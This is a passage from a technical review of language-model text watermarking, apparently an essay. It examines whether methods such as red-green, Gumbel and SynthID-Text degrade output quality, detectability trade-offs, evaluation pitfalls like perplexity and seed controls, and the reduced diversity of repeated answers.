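A provider uses one key in many contexts rather than using every possible key. Each new context gets unrelated scores, so the gains and losses mostly cancel across different questions. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) states the assumption behind this, which is that with a fixed key, the guarantee depends on different short runs of tokens getting independent random numbers. To reduce the remaining distortion, the paper proposes choosing each response's key at random from a set, but this weakens detection because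 the detector has to test every key. The bound still applies when keys rotate. If a detector that tries the whole set still catches 99% of watermarked text and wrongly flags only 1% of other text, the mixture of all those keys is at least 0.98 away from the original distribution.

The cancellation fails when someone asks the same thing repeatedly, because the same scores recur. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, sides with Gruber for this reason, and cites Google's own statement that repeated answers become more alike, which merely swapping random numbers should not cause. Erz, a text-analysis scholar who uses generative AI in research, worries in *On AI Text Watermarking* (2026) that a statistical preference for certain tokens could affect research conclusions, and notes that nobody knows the effect on such uses. The worry is reasonable for a study that sends thousands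 of near-identical prompts under one key.

On varied questions, scores can stay the same even when the distance is large. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 school mathematics problems. It solved 272 without a watermark and, with watermarks carrying a three-bit message, 272 with ArcMark and 270 with BiMark. Solving math problems leaves less room for choice than writing ordinary prose, so the distances were probably smaller there than in the test of single tokens.

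A cryptographically undetectable watermark doesn't change any quality score that a computer can efficiently calculate. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, explains that if a score did change, it could be used to test for the watermark. The key holder can still detect the mark, so the bound applies in full, and the distance may be 0.98 even though no such score changes. This guarantee doesn't cover two popular methods, the red–green watermark and Aaronson's, which *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classes as detectable in this cryptographic sense.

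The critics are therefore right that every detectable watermark changes the distribution of a model's text, but they need measurements to show that the change makes the text worse.

### Four explanations for a measured loss

If a researcher adds a supposedly distribution-preserving watermark to a model and the model's benchmark score falls by three points, the first step is to rule out chance. Nemecek and colleagues did this with a seed control, a second set of unmarked answers generated from a different random seed. If the watermark's effect is clearly larger than the difference between the two unmarked sets, there are four likely explanations.

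The researcher may have run the method in a distortionary setting. For example, the three-candidate version of SynthID-Text lowers a word's probability from 90% to 88.2% on average. Small shifts like this, repeated wherever more than one word is possible, could add up over a long answer.

Or the researcher may have tested only one or a few keys. With the Gumbel watermark and a fixed key, the model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so ten samples per question contain no more information than one. On a test of 364 problems, each with a 60% chance of success, the standard error is about 0.8 points with ten independent samples per problem and about 2.6 points with ten identical ones. A three-point loss that would be unlikely to arise by chance with independent samples could therefore easily do so with a single key.

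Repeated contexts are a third possibility. Unless the sampler masks them, the watermark selects the same token each time the context recurs, as *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) points out. Suppose an even choice between two words comes up three times after the same phrase. An ordinary sampler picks the same word all three times in 25% of answers, while a Gumbel watermark without masking does so in every answer. Averaged over keys, each word still has a 50% probability at each position, so the guarantee holds for single tokens but not for the whole answer.

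In *Mark My Words* (2023), the only watermarks that matched the unmarked model on the programming benchmark APPS took their random numbers from a sufficiently long fixed list instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. This may be because code constantly repeats short phrases.

Finally, the unmarked model may have used different decoding settings. Goedecke (2026) notes in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that temperature zero leaves no room for a mark. If a researcher compares an unmarked model at temperature zero with a marked one at temperature 1, the temperature difference alone changes the answers. A token with a probability of 75% appears every time at temperature zero but only three-quarters of the time at temperature 1. Smaller mismatches are easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues sampled from the 53 most likely tokens for their own watermark and from the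 50 most likely for the methods they compared it with, though that difference is probably harmless.

Four checks can tell these explanations apart. The one that takes the least compute is to apply the watermark under thousands of random keys to a few next-token distributions, taken exactly as they enter the watermarking step, and see whether the average for each equals the original. This requires no generated text. The other checks are to repeat the benchmark with many fresh keys, to mask repeated contexts, and to run the watermarking software with new random numbers at every token instead of the keyed ones.

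| Cause of the loss | Does the one-token average match? | Loss averaged over many fresh keys | Loss with repeated contexts masked | Loss with unkeyed random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortionary setting | No | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Too few keys | Yes | Averages out | Remains | Disappears |
| Repeated contexts | Yes | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Different decoding of the baseline | Yes | Remains | Remains | Remains |

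Nemecek and colleagues found a loss that needs this kind of diagnosis. With SynthID-Text, 60.7% of Llama's programs passed their tests, compared with 63.8% without it, and the two unwatermarked sets showed no comparable difference. Gemma showed no loss. They used the non-distortionary configuration and the same sampling settings throughout, so a distortionary setting or mismatched decoding is unlikely to explain the loss unless the software has a bug.

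The choice of key may explain the three-point difference on Llama. On Gemma, both comparisons used ten samples per problem, but the 95% confidence interval was 3.5 points wide for the watermark's effect and only 1.4 points wide for the difference between the two unmarked sets. That would happen if watermarked answers to the same problem resembled each other more than unmarked ones do. Running Llama again with a few dozen new keys would show whether the three-point difference averages out.

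## The view that the cost depends on the method, its strength and where it is applied

Researchers who design watermarks usually describe a trade-off between detectability and text quality. A mark that is easy to detect makes the text worse, while one weak enough to leave the text unchanged can't be detected, so the designer picks a point in between. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) write in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a weaker mark can minimize the effect on quality, and that the same system will mark code more weakly than stories because code leaves fewer choices open.

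Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) measured such a curve in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*. They had LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, translate English into German with red–green watermarks of three strengths. When the watermark was strong enough for their detector to catch it in half of 50-token texts, the model kept 93% of its usual translation score. It kept 92% at 75% detection, but only 76% at 95% detection.

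### The highest score within a limit

Gloaguen and colleagues derive most known watermarks from one optimisation problem. A typical detector adds up the keyed scores of the tokens in a text, so a watermark is most detectable when those tokens have the highest scores. If g(a) is the score of token a, p(a) is its probability in the model and q(a) is its probability after watermarking, then the expected score of the next token is Σ q(a) · g(a).

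Without any limit the solution is useless. The sampler would take the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary at every step, whatever the model had predicted, and produce gibberish that is very easy to detect. So the problem needs a constraint:

maximise the average over keys of Σ q(a) · g(a), subject to D ≤ ε

Here D is some measure of distortion and ε is the amount the designer will accept. Different choices of D lead to different watermarks.

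One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · log(q(a)/p(a)), which is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. In practice it is easier to charge a price for distortion than to enforce a limit at every token, so the sampler maximises:

Σ q(a) · g(a) − (1/δ) · KL(q‖p)

Setting the derivative to zero for each token, and requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives:

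q(a) = p(a) · exp(δ · g(a)) / constant

If g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, this is exactly the red–green watermark. A large bonus δ corresponds to a small penalty on distortion.

Replacing the divergence with half of another standard measure, χ² = Σ (q(a) − p(a))² / p(a), and setting its weight to one gives q(a) = p(a) · (1 + g(a) − r) by the same steps. This is the formula for one round of a two-candidate tournament. A tournament of 30 rounds solves the problem 30 times. Each round limits the distance from the previous round's output, not from the model's own distribution, so the changes can add up.

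The Gumbel watermark results when the scores are Gumbel noise and the limit requires the watermarked distribution q, averaged over all keys, to equal the model's original distribution p. No other distribution-preserving watermark that uses such scores and a detector that adds them up is more detectable. Relaxing the limit gives the distortionary version, which, averaged over keys, is equivalent to raising the temperature. If the temperature rises by half and there are only two possible words, the probability of a 90% word falls to 81%.

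| What the designer limits | Where the limit applies | Resulting watermark |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Under each key | Red–green |
| χ² distance | Under each key, round by round | Tournament sampling |
| KL divergence | On average over keys | Gumbel |
| Perplexity | Under each key | New method that mixes at most two tokens |
| Perplexity | On average over keys | New method similar to the Gumbel watermark |

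Gloaguen and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The red–green watermark gave the best detection for a given KL divergence, and a χ² watermark gave the best detection for a given χ² distance. The ranking therefore depends partly on the measure of distortion.

When watermarked text had the same perplexity as unmarked text, the new method with an average limit was the most detectable, followed by the Gumbel watermark and then SynthID-Text. It also had the best trade-off between detectability and quality when quality was measured by accuracy on two programming benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark. But a sampler could keep average perplexity constant and still change the distribution, by choosing both very likely and very unlikely words more often so that the two effects cancel.

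The framework is limited in that it optimises one token at a time, takes the detector as given and doesn't cover cryptographically undetectable watermarks.

### Hard and soft limits

Gloaguen and colleagues call a limit hard if it holds under every key and soft if it holds only on average. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability. A red–green watermark with δ = 2 then changes the distribution by a KL divergence of 0.33 under a key that puts one word on the green list and the other on the red. The Gumbel watermark changes it by 0.69, the maximum for an even choice between two words, but leaves the distribution unchanged when averaged over keys. Anthropic's promise about Claude is soft, whereas the lower bound on total variation distance concerns distortion in the hard sense.

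A soft limit can make a model's answers less varied. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that if the scores are continuous and the only limit is soft, there is an optimal watermark that always produces the same text from the same key and prompt. The detector has no access to randomness that doesn't come from the key, so removing that randomness doesn't make the watermark harder to detect. In their measurements at a 95% detection rate, the methods that kept quality highest also tended to give the least varied answers to a repeated prompt.

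### What each setting costs

The main control in a red–green watermark is δ. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025), which tests a related method on 64-token texts, found that raising δ generally reduced missed detections and raised perplexity. The odds of picking a green token grow exponentially with δ. Suppose the right next token is red and has a probability of 99.9%, and all the green tokens together have 0.1%. The sampler then picks a green token 0.7% of the time with δ at 2, and 96% of the time with δ at 10.

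The green share γ determines how much each token counts as evidence. One red token cancels one green token in the z-score when half the vocabulary is green, but it takes nine when only a tenth is. The bonus changes the choice between two competing words when they land on different lists, and a small green share makes that less likely. The chance is 2γ(1 − γ), or 50% at a green share of one half and 18% at one tenth. When Ajith and colleagues searched for the settings that raised perplexity least, they always ended up with a green share of 10% or 25%.

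In a tournament with two candidates per match, adding rounds strengthens the watermark without changing each word's average probability over keys, but it makes the choice of words less random under any one key and adds computing time. *TextSeal* measured an overhead of 0.4% to 1.1% per token for ten rounds. Using more than two candidates per match does change the average. A word with a probability of 90% falls to 84.8% with five candidates and 78.7% with ten.

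Seeding with a short window of preceding tokens causes repetition, but a longer window makes the watermark more fragile under editing. *TextSeal* uses three tokens and leaves repeated windows unmasked in most of its tests, on the grounds that they are rare at that length.

A designer can also exempt some tokens. *AGMark* (2026), a watermark for models that describe images, keeps the tokens that matter most to the meaning off the red list. Exempting more of them generally improved the text and reduced hallucinations, but left fewer tokens to carry the signal. Other methods exempt tokens that the model is nearly certain of, and a provider could watermark only a reasoning model's final answer.

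A better detector can catch more watermarked texts without changing them, so a provider that has one can use a weaker watermark. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) tried two detectors on red–green watermarks. In their Wikipedia test, counting green tokens caught about 91% of watermarked texts. Comparing the text's probability with and without the watermark caught about 99%, but this method requires running the model.

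Many researchers choose watermark settings by rule of thumb. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) calculates them from a target detection rate and reports much less distortion for the same detectability. Some of the damage in published tests may therefore come from careless tuning.

### Comparing methods at the same detection rate

Weakening a watermark can make it look harmless, so a fair comparison first adjusts every method until its detector catches the same share of marked texts at the same false-alarm rate, and then measures quality.

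*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for watermarked models, shows that comparing watermarks at different strengths can be badly misleading. The researchers tested four watermarks on Llama 2 7B, first at a 70% detection rate and then at 95%. The worst of the four at 70% had an average quality score of 14.5, while the best at 95% scored 11.2. The worst method at the lower strength would therefore rank first if its rivals were tested only at the higher one.

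Matching the average isn't always enough. At the 70% setting, three of the four detectors caught none of the marked answers to short factual questions but almost all of the long ones.

Another approach is to plot each method's detectability against its distortion and find the frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) compares nine methods this way. Four are on the frontier, including SynthID-Text and the paper's own method, but the basic red–green and Gumbel watermarks are not. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studies watermarks that a model adds while rewriting an existing text. It finds instead that the Gumbel watermark performs better than all the others under ordinary sampling.

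The disagreement could come from the tasks, the detectors or the measures. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* measures detection by the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. SynthID-Text reaches 0.9972 on this measure and the paper's own method 0.9959. A difference that small is weak evidence about detection at a strict false-alarm rate. The paper measures distortion as the absolute change in median perplexity, so chance differences also count as damage. In both studies, however, the basic red–green watermark is not on the frontier.

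### Two early studies of logit-biasing watermarks

Most tests before late 2023 measured only the perplexity of a model's continuations of news-like passages. WaterBench covered nine tasks, including factual questions, long explanations, summaries, code completion and open-ended instructions. Tu and colleagues ran them on Llama 2 7B and InternLM 7B, a Chinese open model. They tested four methods that favour or require green tokens: the red–green watermark, the hard version that bans red tokens, and two variants.

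At 95% detection, watermarking lowered Llama's average score by 60% to 68% and InternLM's by 62% to 73%. At 70% detection, Llama's fell by 31% to 49%. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 rated Llama's answer above that of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time without a watermark, but at most 1.1% of the time with the watermarks at 95% detection. Three human judges, who compared answers at the 70% setting, largely agreed with GPT-4.

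The settings explain much of this. Tu and colleagues set the detection threshold at a z-score of about 4 and required 95% detection on average over all nine tasks, although the reference answers in three of them average fewer than three words. If half the vocabulary is green, a text needs at least 16 tokens, all of them green, to reach a z-score of 4. If a tenth is green, two green tokens are enough. To meet the detection requirement, Tu and colleagues therefore used green shares of 25% or less. For the methods that add a bonus δ to green tokens, they raised it from the 2 used by Kirchenbauer and colleagues to 10 or 15. With a bonus that large, the sampler overrides the model even where the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and one answer about gold mining repeats "In recent history" until it reaches the length limit.

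In an appendix to WaterBench, Tu and colleagues also tested two versions of a distribution-preserving watermark on Llama. The average score fell by 1.3% with one and rose by 2.8% with the other, but detection rates were only 54% and 65%. They present this as more evidence of a trade-off between strength and quality. Yet the best logit-biasing method lowered the score by 31% at a similar detection rate of 69%. The comparison is rough because the detectors were different, but the small difference in detection rates cannot explain such a large gap in scores.

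Ajith and colleagues criticised WaterBench for choosing its settings somewhat arbitrarily. They calibrated three logit-biasing watermarks on 50-token passages at a 1% false-alarm rate, and chose the settings that raised perplexity least. At their middle strength, with 75% detection, δ ranged from 0.9 to 2.1. They tested LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B on nine datasets, and reported how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained after watermarking.

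The typical losses at the middle strength were 10% to 20% on classification, about 7% on multiple-choice questions, 10% to 15% on short answers and 5% to 15% on translation. On average, LLaMA 7B kept 92% of its advantage with the basic red–green watermark, 94% with a version whose detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens, and 79% with one that bases the green list on the meaning of the preceding text. Two stronger LLaMA models lost slightly less.

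Classification suffered most because every question in a test ends with the same words, such as "Answer:", so the key favours the same label every time. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, there is a 19% chance that "no" is green and "yes" is red, and the same chance of the reverse. Ajith and colleagues found that about 19% of keys reduced OPT to guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice options were much longer, averaging 17 or 34 words. Each therefore contained a similar share of green tokens, and the ranking of the options rarely changed.

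Neither study tested the Gumbel watermark or SynthID-Text, which Google described in print about a year later. Ajith and colleagues' classification and short-answer results couldn't apply to those two methods anyway, because the models always gave the most likely label or token, leaving no random draw to replace. *WaterSearch* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that watermarking noticeably degrades performance on harder tasks, but the studies support that conclusion only for logit-biasing methods at the strengths they used.

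## Whether ordinary prose gets worse

An unwatermarked model usually answers the same prompt differently each time, and a reader may well prefer one answer to another. A single watermarked answer that reads worse than an unmarked one is therefore not yet evidence of harm. To show that watermarking harms ordinary prose, such as explanations, letters and reviews, a study would have to find that watermarked answers are worse on average, and by more than two sets of unmarked answers differ by chance.

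A seed control compares two unmarked runs to measure how much answers differ by chance. For example, if a watermarked answer shares only 40% of its words with an unmarked one, but two unmarked answers also share only 40%, the watermark has not increased the difference.

The control is essential for measures of difference, like this one. For measures of quality, the average scores of two unmarked sets should differ only by chance, so the control mainly indicates how large chance differences are.

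### Why perplexity is a poor guide

Most watermarking papers report perplexity, because a computer can calculate it for any text without human raters or a reference answer. If p(t) is the probability that a scoring model gives to the token at position t in a text of T tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(t))

A perplexity of 5 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures predictability, which is not the same as quality.

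Kim and colleagues note that the perplexity of watermarked text combines two quantities. If P is the model's own distribution and Q the watermarked one, and P does the scoring, then the average surprise, −log P, is:

average surprise = entropy of Q + KL(Q‖P)

Watermarks usually lower the entropy and raise the divergence, and the two changes can cancel. In the even choice between "overcast" and "grey", an ordinary sampler has an entropy of 1 bit and no divergence. With the Gumbel watermark, the key determines the word, so the entropy falls to zero and the divergence rises to 1 bit. The sum is 1 bit in both cases, so perplexity does not reveal the change.

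Perplexity rises when a watermark moves probability towards less likely words. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%. A red–green watermark with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green raises the average surprise of that choice from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. The increase is the same whether the less likely word is a harmless synonym, such as "large" for "big", or a wrong surname, which seriously misleads readers.

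In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) tested a message-carrying watermark that adds a bonus of 6 to half of the vocabulary. The watermark raised the median perplexity of Llama 2 7B's continuations from 4.22 to 9.58. Yet when another language model compared 200-token reviews and social media posts by Mistral 7B Instruct, it picked the watermarked version as more believable as human writing in 53.7% of pairs and the unmarked version in 43.4%.

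The unmarked text was generated at a temperature of 0.6 and the watermarked text at a temperature of zero, so the comparison mixes two changes and doesn't show that the watermark improved the writing. The perplexity and preference results also come from different models. Still, they suggest that a bonus large enough to double perplexity doesn't necessarily make a judge like the text less.

Perplexity can also stay flat or fall while the text gets worse, usually because of repetition. Suppose a text averages 2 bits of surprise per token, which is a perplexity of 4. If half of it turns into a loop that the scoring model predicts almost perfectly, the average falls to about 1 bit and the perplexity to about 2, which is a better score.

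*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) reports an extreme case from a watermark that changes a model's internal activations instead of its sampling. One setting produced text such as "The singular and singularly singular singular and singularly singular", yet its perplexity was only 1.15 times the normal level. A second scoring model gave a similar result because the text was easy to predict.

The same problem affects red–green watermarks. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, compared two hash functions for choosing the green list. At δ = 10, the function that gave lower perplexity reduced a measure of variety within the text from 0.70 to 0.40, while the other reduced it only to 0.62. Choosing by perplexity would have favoured the more repetitive text. *WeaveMark* (2026) found that unmarked text from a compressed 8-billion-parameter model can also loop, so low perplexity is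 hard to interpret even without a watermark.

### Similarity scores, model judges and human raters

To measure semantic similarity, researchers use an embedding model to turn each of two texts into a list of numbers, then score how similar the lists are. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and identical texts score 1. Researchers can use this score to detect when a watermark has pulled answers off topic. It is much less sensitive to a wrong date, a missing "not" or a clumsy sentence, because these barely change what a long answer is about.

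A language model can also judge which of two answers is better, but such judges often favour whichever answer comes first. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) therefore shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts a win only if it picks the same answer both times. All other pairs count as ties. This is fair to both answers, but it hides small differences, because when two answers are close in quality the judge's choice will often change with their order and produce a tie.

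Model judges' ratings match human ratings only loosely. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), which watermarks documents by rewriting them, checked its judge against human ratings. The correlation was 0.46 for the difference in quality between two answers, and 0.24 for how much information two sentences shared. The human raters also agreed only loosely with each other, scoring about 0.45 for answer quality on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such noise pulls results towards a draw, so a draw could mean that the texts are equally good or that the judge failed to detect a difference.

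Human ratings are still the closest thing to a direct test of how prose reads. But they are expensive, and most studies show raters short answers, which may end before a slight stiffness of style starts to annoy the reader.

### A test with a seed control

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers using perplexity, similarity and a model judge, and included a control for the random seed. They used the public SynthID-Text software in its non-distortionary configuration on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times, once with the watermark, once without it from the same seed, and once without it from a different seed. If any of the three answers to a prompt was empty or a refusal, the researchers dropped all three, which removed four prompts for one model.

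They also decided before the runs what would count as no meaningful difference. Perplexity had to change by no more than 5% in either direction, and the judge's win rate for watermarked answers had to fall between 0.45 and 0.55. A model from a third family, Qwen3, computed the perplexity. The judge, an instruction-tuned model from the same family, compared the answers in both orders. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

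| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change with the watermark | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Perplexity change with a new seed only | 0.0% (−1.9 to +2.0) | +1.5% (−1.3 to +4.3) |
| Judge's win rate for watermarked answers | 0.501 (0.484 to 0.518) | 0.515 (0.490 to 0.540) |
| Similarity, watermarked and unmarked | 0.946 (0.942 to 0.950) | 0.927 (0.922 to 0.934) |
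| Similarity, two unmarked answers | 0.945 (0.941 to 0.949) | 0.928 (0.922 to 0.934) |

Every result fell within the limits. On Llama, varying the seed changed perplexity more than adding the watermark did. Watermarked and unmarked answers had a similarity score of 0.946, almost exactly the same as the score between two unmarked answers.

The limits for the judge were looser than they appear because the judge called most pairs a tie. The narrow intervals imply that each tie counted as half a win and that only about 15% of the Gemma pairs had a winner. The win rate could therefore fall to 0.45 only if the unmarked answer won about five out of six of those decided pairs. This makes the confidence intervals more informative than the fact that the results passed. On Gemma, the lower end of 0.484 is still consistent with the unmarked answer winning about 61% of the decided pairs.

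The watermark was also fairly weak, with a detection rate of only 39% at 200 tokens. A test in which the key decided more of the words would have been more likely to reveal any drop in quality.

The researchers tested task correctness in the same way, with 364 programming problems. They allowed a difference of up to five percentage points in the share of programs that passed their tests. Gemma was well within this limit. With the watermark, 61.8% of its programs passed, compared with 61.4% without it, a difference of +0.4 points (−1.4 to +2.1). The difference for the seed control was −0.6 points.

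Llama didn't meet the limit. It lost 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero and extends just past five points. The paper's figure of "at most three points" is the best estimate of the loss, not an upper limit. Between 25% and 31% of programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so the whole loss must come from the remaining programs, where it amounts to a little over four points.

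### Human comparisons in five languages

*TextSeal* reports the largest published side-by-side test with human raters. Its watermark is a distribution-preserving variant of the Gumbel method that switches randomly between two keys. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, with and without the watermark. Three native-level speakers with postgraduate education compared each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. They could prefer either answer, or call both equally good or equally bad.

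By majority vote, raters preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and the other 4,737 pairs were ties. The net preference for watermarked answers was 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to +1.4. In English alone, raters preferred the unmarked answer in 146 pairs and the watermarked one in 124, a difference well within chance.

The researchers set a margin of five points and concluded that the two versions were equivalent overall. This margin is generous. Only 21% of pairs had a winner, so a net loss of five points would mean that the unmarked answer won 62% of those pairs. The interval is much stronger evidence, since it makes a net loss of more than 0.6 points unlikely.

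Some of the ties reflect weak answers or disagreement among the raters, not a judgement that the two texts were equally good. In 1,157 pairs, most raters found both answers equally bad. In another 706, the three raters all chose different options, which the researchers also counted as a tie. All three raters agreed on 54% of the English pairs but only 17% of the Japanese ones. The answers were short, because the instructions asked for 50 to 150 words of plain prose.

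Even so, this is better evidence about how prose reads than the thumbs-up rates from Gemini, because each rater saw both versions. The watermark was also reasonably strong, since the detector caught 63% of the answers at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Logit-biasing methods on prose

Logit-biasing methods have more acceptable words to choose from in prose than in the one-word labels that suffered most in the tests by Ajith and colleagues. The loss of quality is still measurable and grows with the bonus. Ceppi and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had Qwen3-8B continue 500 web texts at a temperature of 1. Without a watermark, perplexity was about 5.4. The table shows how much the standard red–green watermark raised it.

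| Bonus δ | Half the vocabulary green | A quarter green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | +5% |
| 2 | +18% | +25% |
| 5 | +74% | +128% |
| 10 | +123% | +207% |

With half the vocabulary green, the average z-score was 3.2 at δ = 1, 5.8 at 2, 10.3 at 5 and 11.8 at 10. The largest bonus therefore made the text much less predictable but only slightly easier to detect. The 18% rise in perplexity at δ = 2 is also far above the 5% limit that SynthID-Text met, so perplexity can detect a distortionary watermark of ordinary strength, though this doesn't show how the watermark affects readers.

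*BiMark* (2025) scored summaries and translations by how many words and phrases they shared with a human reference. As δ rose from 1 to 2, the summary score fell from 37.97 to 36.99 and the translation score from 21.36 to 19.63. A good synonym that isn't in the reference also lowers these scores, so part of the fall may be harmless. At δ = 3, *WeaveMark* found noticeably higher perplexity with two logit-biasing methods than with the distribution-preserving BiMark.

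Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, found larger losses. They tested watermarks on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They scored the text with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Text with the red–green watermark or one of two related watermarks scored 7.5 to 11.5 points lower, at detection rates of 99% to 100% with 2.3% false alarms. It also lost at least half of its distinct word pairs. Its perplexity fell to between 0.30 and 0.42 of the normal level, which a reader might have taken for an improvement without the other measures.

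In the same experiment, SynthID-Text reduced reward by only 0.2 points on the 9B model and 2.8 on the 2B model, but it also lowered perplexity by 28% and 38% respectively. Nemecek and colleagues used the same toolkit on the instruction-tuned 9B model and found that perplexity changed by only 0.3%.

Chance probably doesn't explain falls this large. The test by Nemecek and colleagues had a margin of error of about two percentage points with 500 prompts, which would be between four and five with the 100 prompts that Harel-Canada and Sahai used. Base models may vary more, but probably not enough to explain the falls. Mismatched sampling settings, or base models that fell into loops more often with the watermark, seem more plausible. Harel-Canada and Sahai suspect that the small sample or an imperfect implementation explains the loss of reward, since the published method guarantees no such loss.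 They had no seed control and no human raters, so their experiment can't settle the question.

### How small an effect these tests could miss

A study that finds no difference can rule out only differences large enough for it to detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the standard rule of thumb that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. The figures below apply this rule to the judge and the human raters. Net preference is the share of pairs won by watermarked answers minus the share won by unmarked ones.

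| Test | Net preference found | Smallest effect it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, Gemma 2 9B | +0.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Model judge, Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Human raters, English | −1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Human raters, five languages | +0.4 points | 1.7 points |

For perplexity, the corresponding figures are changes of 2.7% on Gemma and 3.6% on Llama.

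Suppose a watermark made one answer in fifty noticeably worse, and raters caught half of these cases. Net preference would fall by one percentage point, which all four tests would probably fail to detect. Most answers would be unaffected, so the large number of ties would make the loss easy to overlook.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a software fault ruined one answer in a thousand, a test with 500 prompts would have a 61% chance of containing no ruined answers, yet the fault would ruin about a thousand answers a day in a service that produced a million.

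The tests also cover a narrow range of writing. None used reports or stories of several thousand words, where a mild habit of phrasing could build up. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) notes that existing evaluation frameworks use English prompts and a single type of quality measure, and argues that this matters little in English but can give misleading results in other languages. The human test in five languages is a partial exception, though its Arabic and Japanese ratings were among the least consistent.

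### What a test on a frontier model would need

All of these experiments used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion. More capable models tend to be more certain of the next word, which gives the watermark less influence over the choice, but people also use them for longer and harder tasks. These results therefore may not apply to them.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that their three-way comparison would settle the question for a deployed model such as Claude. The provider would have to generate the answers, but could do so by changing one setting, without revealing its key. It would also need to disclose its configuration and whether it stops watermarking when the next token is nearly certain, so outsiders could tell whether the test matched the product.

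The number of pairs should depend on the smallest loss worth detecting. If about a fifth of pairs have a winner, as in the human test, detecting a net loss of one percentage point takes around 16,000 pairs, and detecting half a point takes four times as many. Outsiders should choose the prompts, include long documents and several languages, and use raters who know the subject well enough to notice a subtle mistake or a badly chosen word.

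The test should also include answers that the researchers have deliberately made worse, for example by replacing a few well-chosen words with poorer ones. If raters don't prefer the original versions, a tie between watermarked and unmarked text is little evidence that watermarking preserves quality. The three-way test included no such answers, so it can't show whether its judge would have detected a small loss of quality.

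## Whether repeated answers stay varied and still show uncertainty

In all those tests of prose, the raters and model judges saw one watermarked answer to each prompt, but people often want several answers to the same prompt. A writer who dislikes a suggested sentence presses retry, thirty students give a chatbot the same essay question, and a program that needs a reliable answer may ask ten times and take a vote. These uses all depend on getting different answers when the model gives several answers a reasonable probability.

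A watermark that preserves the probability of every single response can still make such answers too alike, because the sampler reuses its key.

### Why the guarantee stops at one response

Suppose two people ask for the weather sentence, and the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. With ordinary sampling, they get the same word half the time. With the Gumbel watermark, they get the same word every time if the key and the preceding tokens are the same. Each person still gets "overcast" half the time over many keys, so the guarantee for a single response holds.

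Other watermarks have the same effect to a lesser degree. Let q(a) be the probability of word a under one key, and suppose its average over keys is the model's own probability p(a). Two answers drawn under the same key both choose a with probability q(a)², so on average over keys:

chance that two answers agree = Σ average of q(a)² = Σ p(a)² + Σ variance of q(a)

Two ordinary answers agree with probability Σ p(a)². Reusing the key adds the variance term to this probability, and that term is zero only if the key never changes any probability. When two words are equally likely, agreement rises from 50% to 56% with one tournament round, to 65% with a red–green watermark at δ = 2, and to more than 90% with 30 tournament rounds.

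A guarantee for several responses would need a stronger condition. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, it is:

average over keys of P(y₁ given the key) · P(y₂ given the key) = P(y₁) · P(y₂)

The supplement to the SynthID-Text article states, in a passage that Keyvan quotes, that the single-sequence guarantee "does not necessarily preserve diversity across multiple responses". It adds that similarity among the responses could lower the quality of a system that generates many and picks the best.

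Dathathri and colleagues could have met the stronger condition by masking repeated windows across responses, but common phrases would soon carry no watermark. Remembering windows across responses may also add computation, according to ETH SRI's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*.

Keyvan reports a test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and gave it the same prompt five times, asking about a memorable seaside trip. All but one of the watermarked answers opened with nearly the same words about a heart that still sings or dances, while three unwatermarked answers each began differently. With so few answers, this is only an illustration, but it is what the formula predicts.

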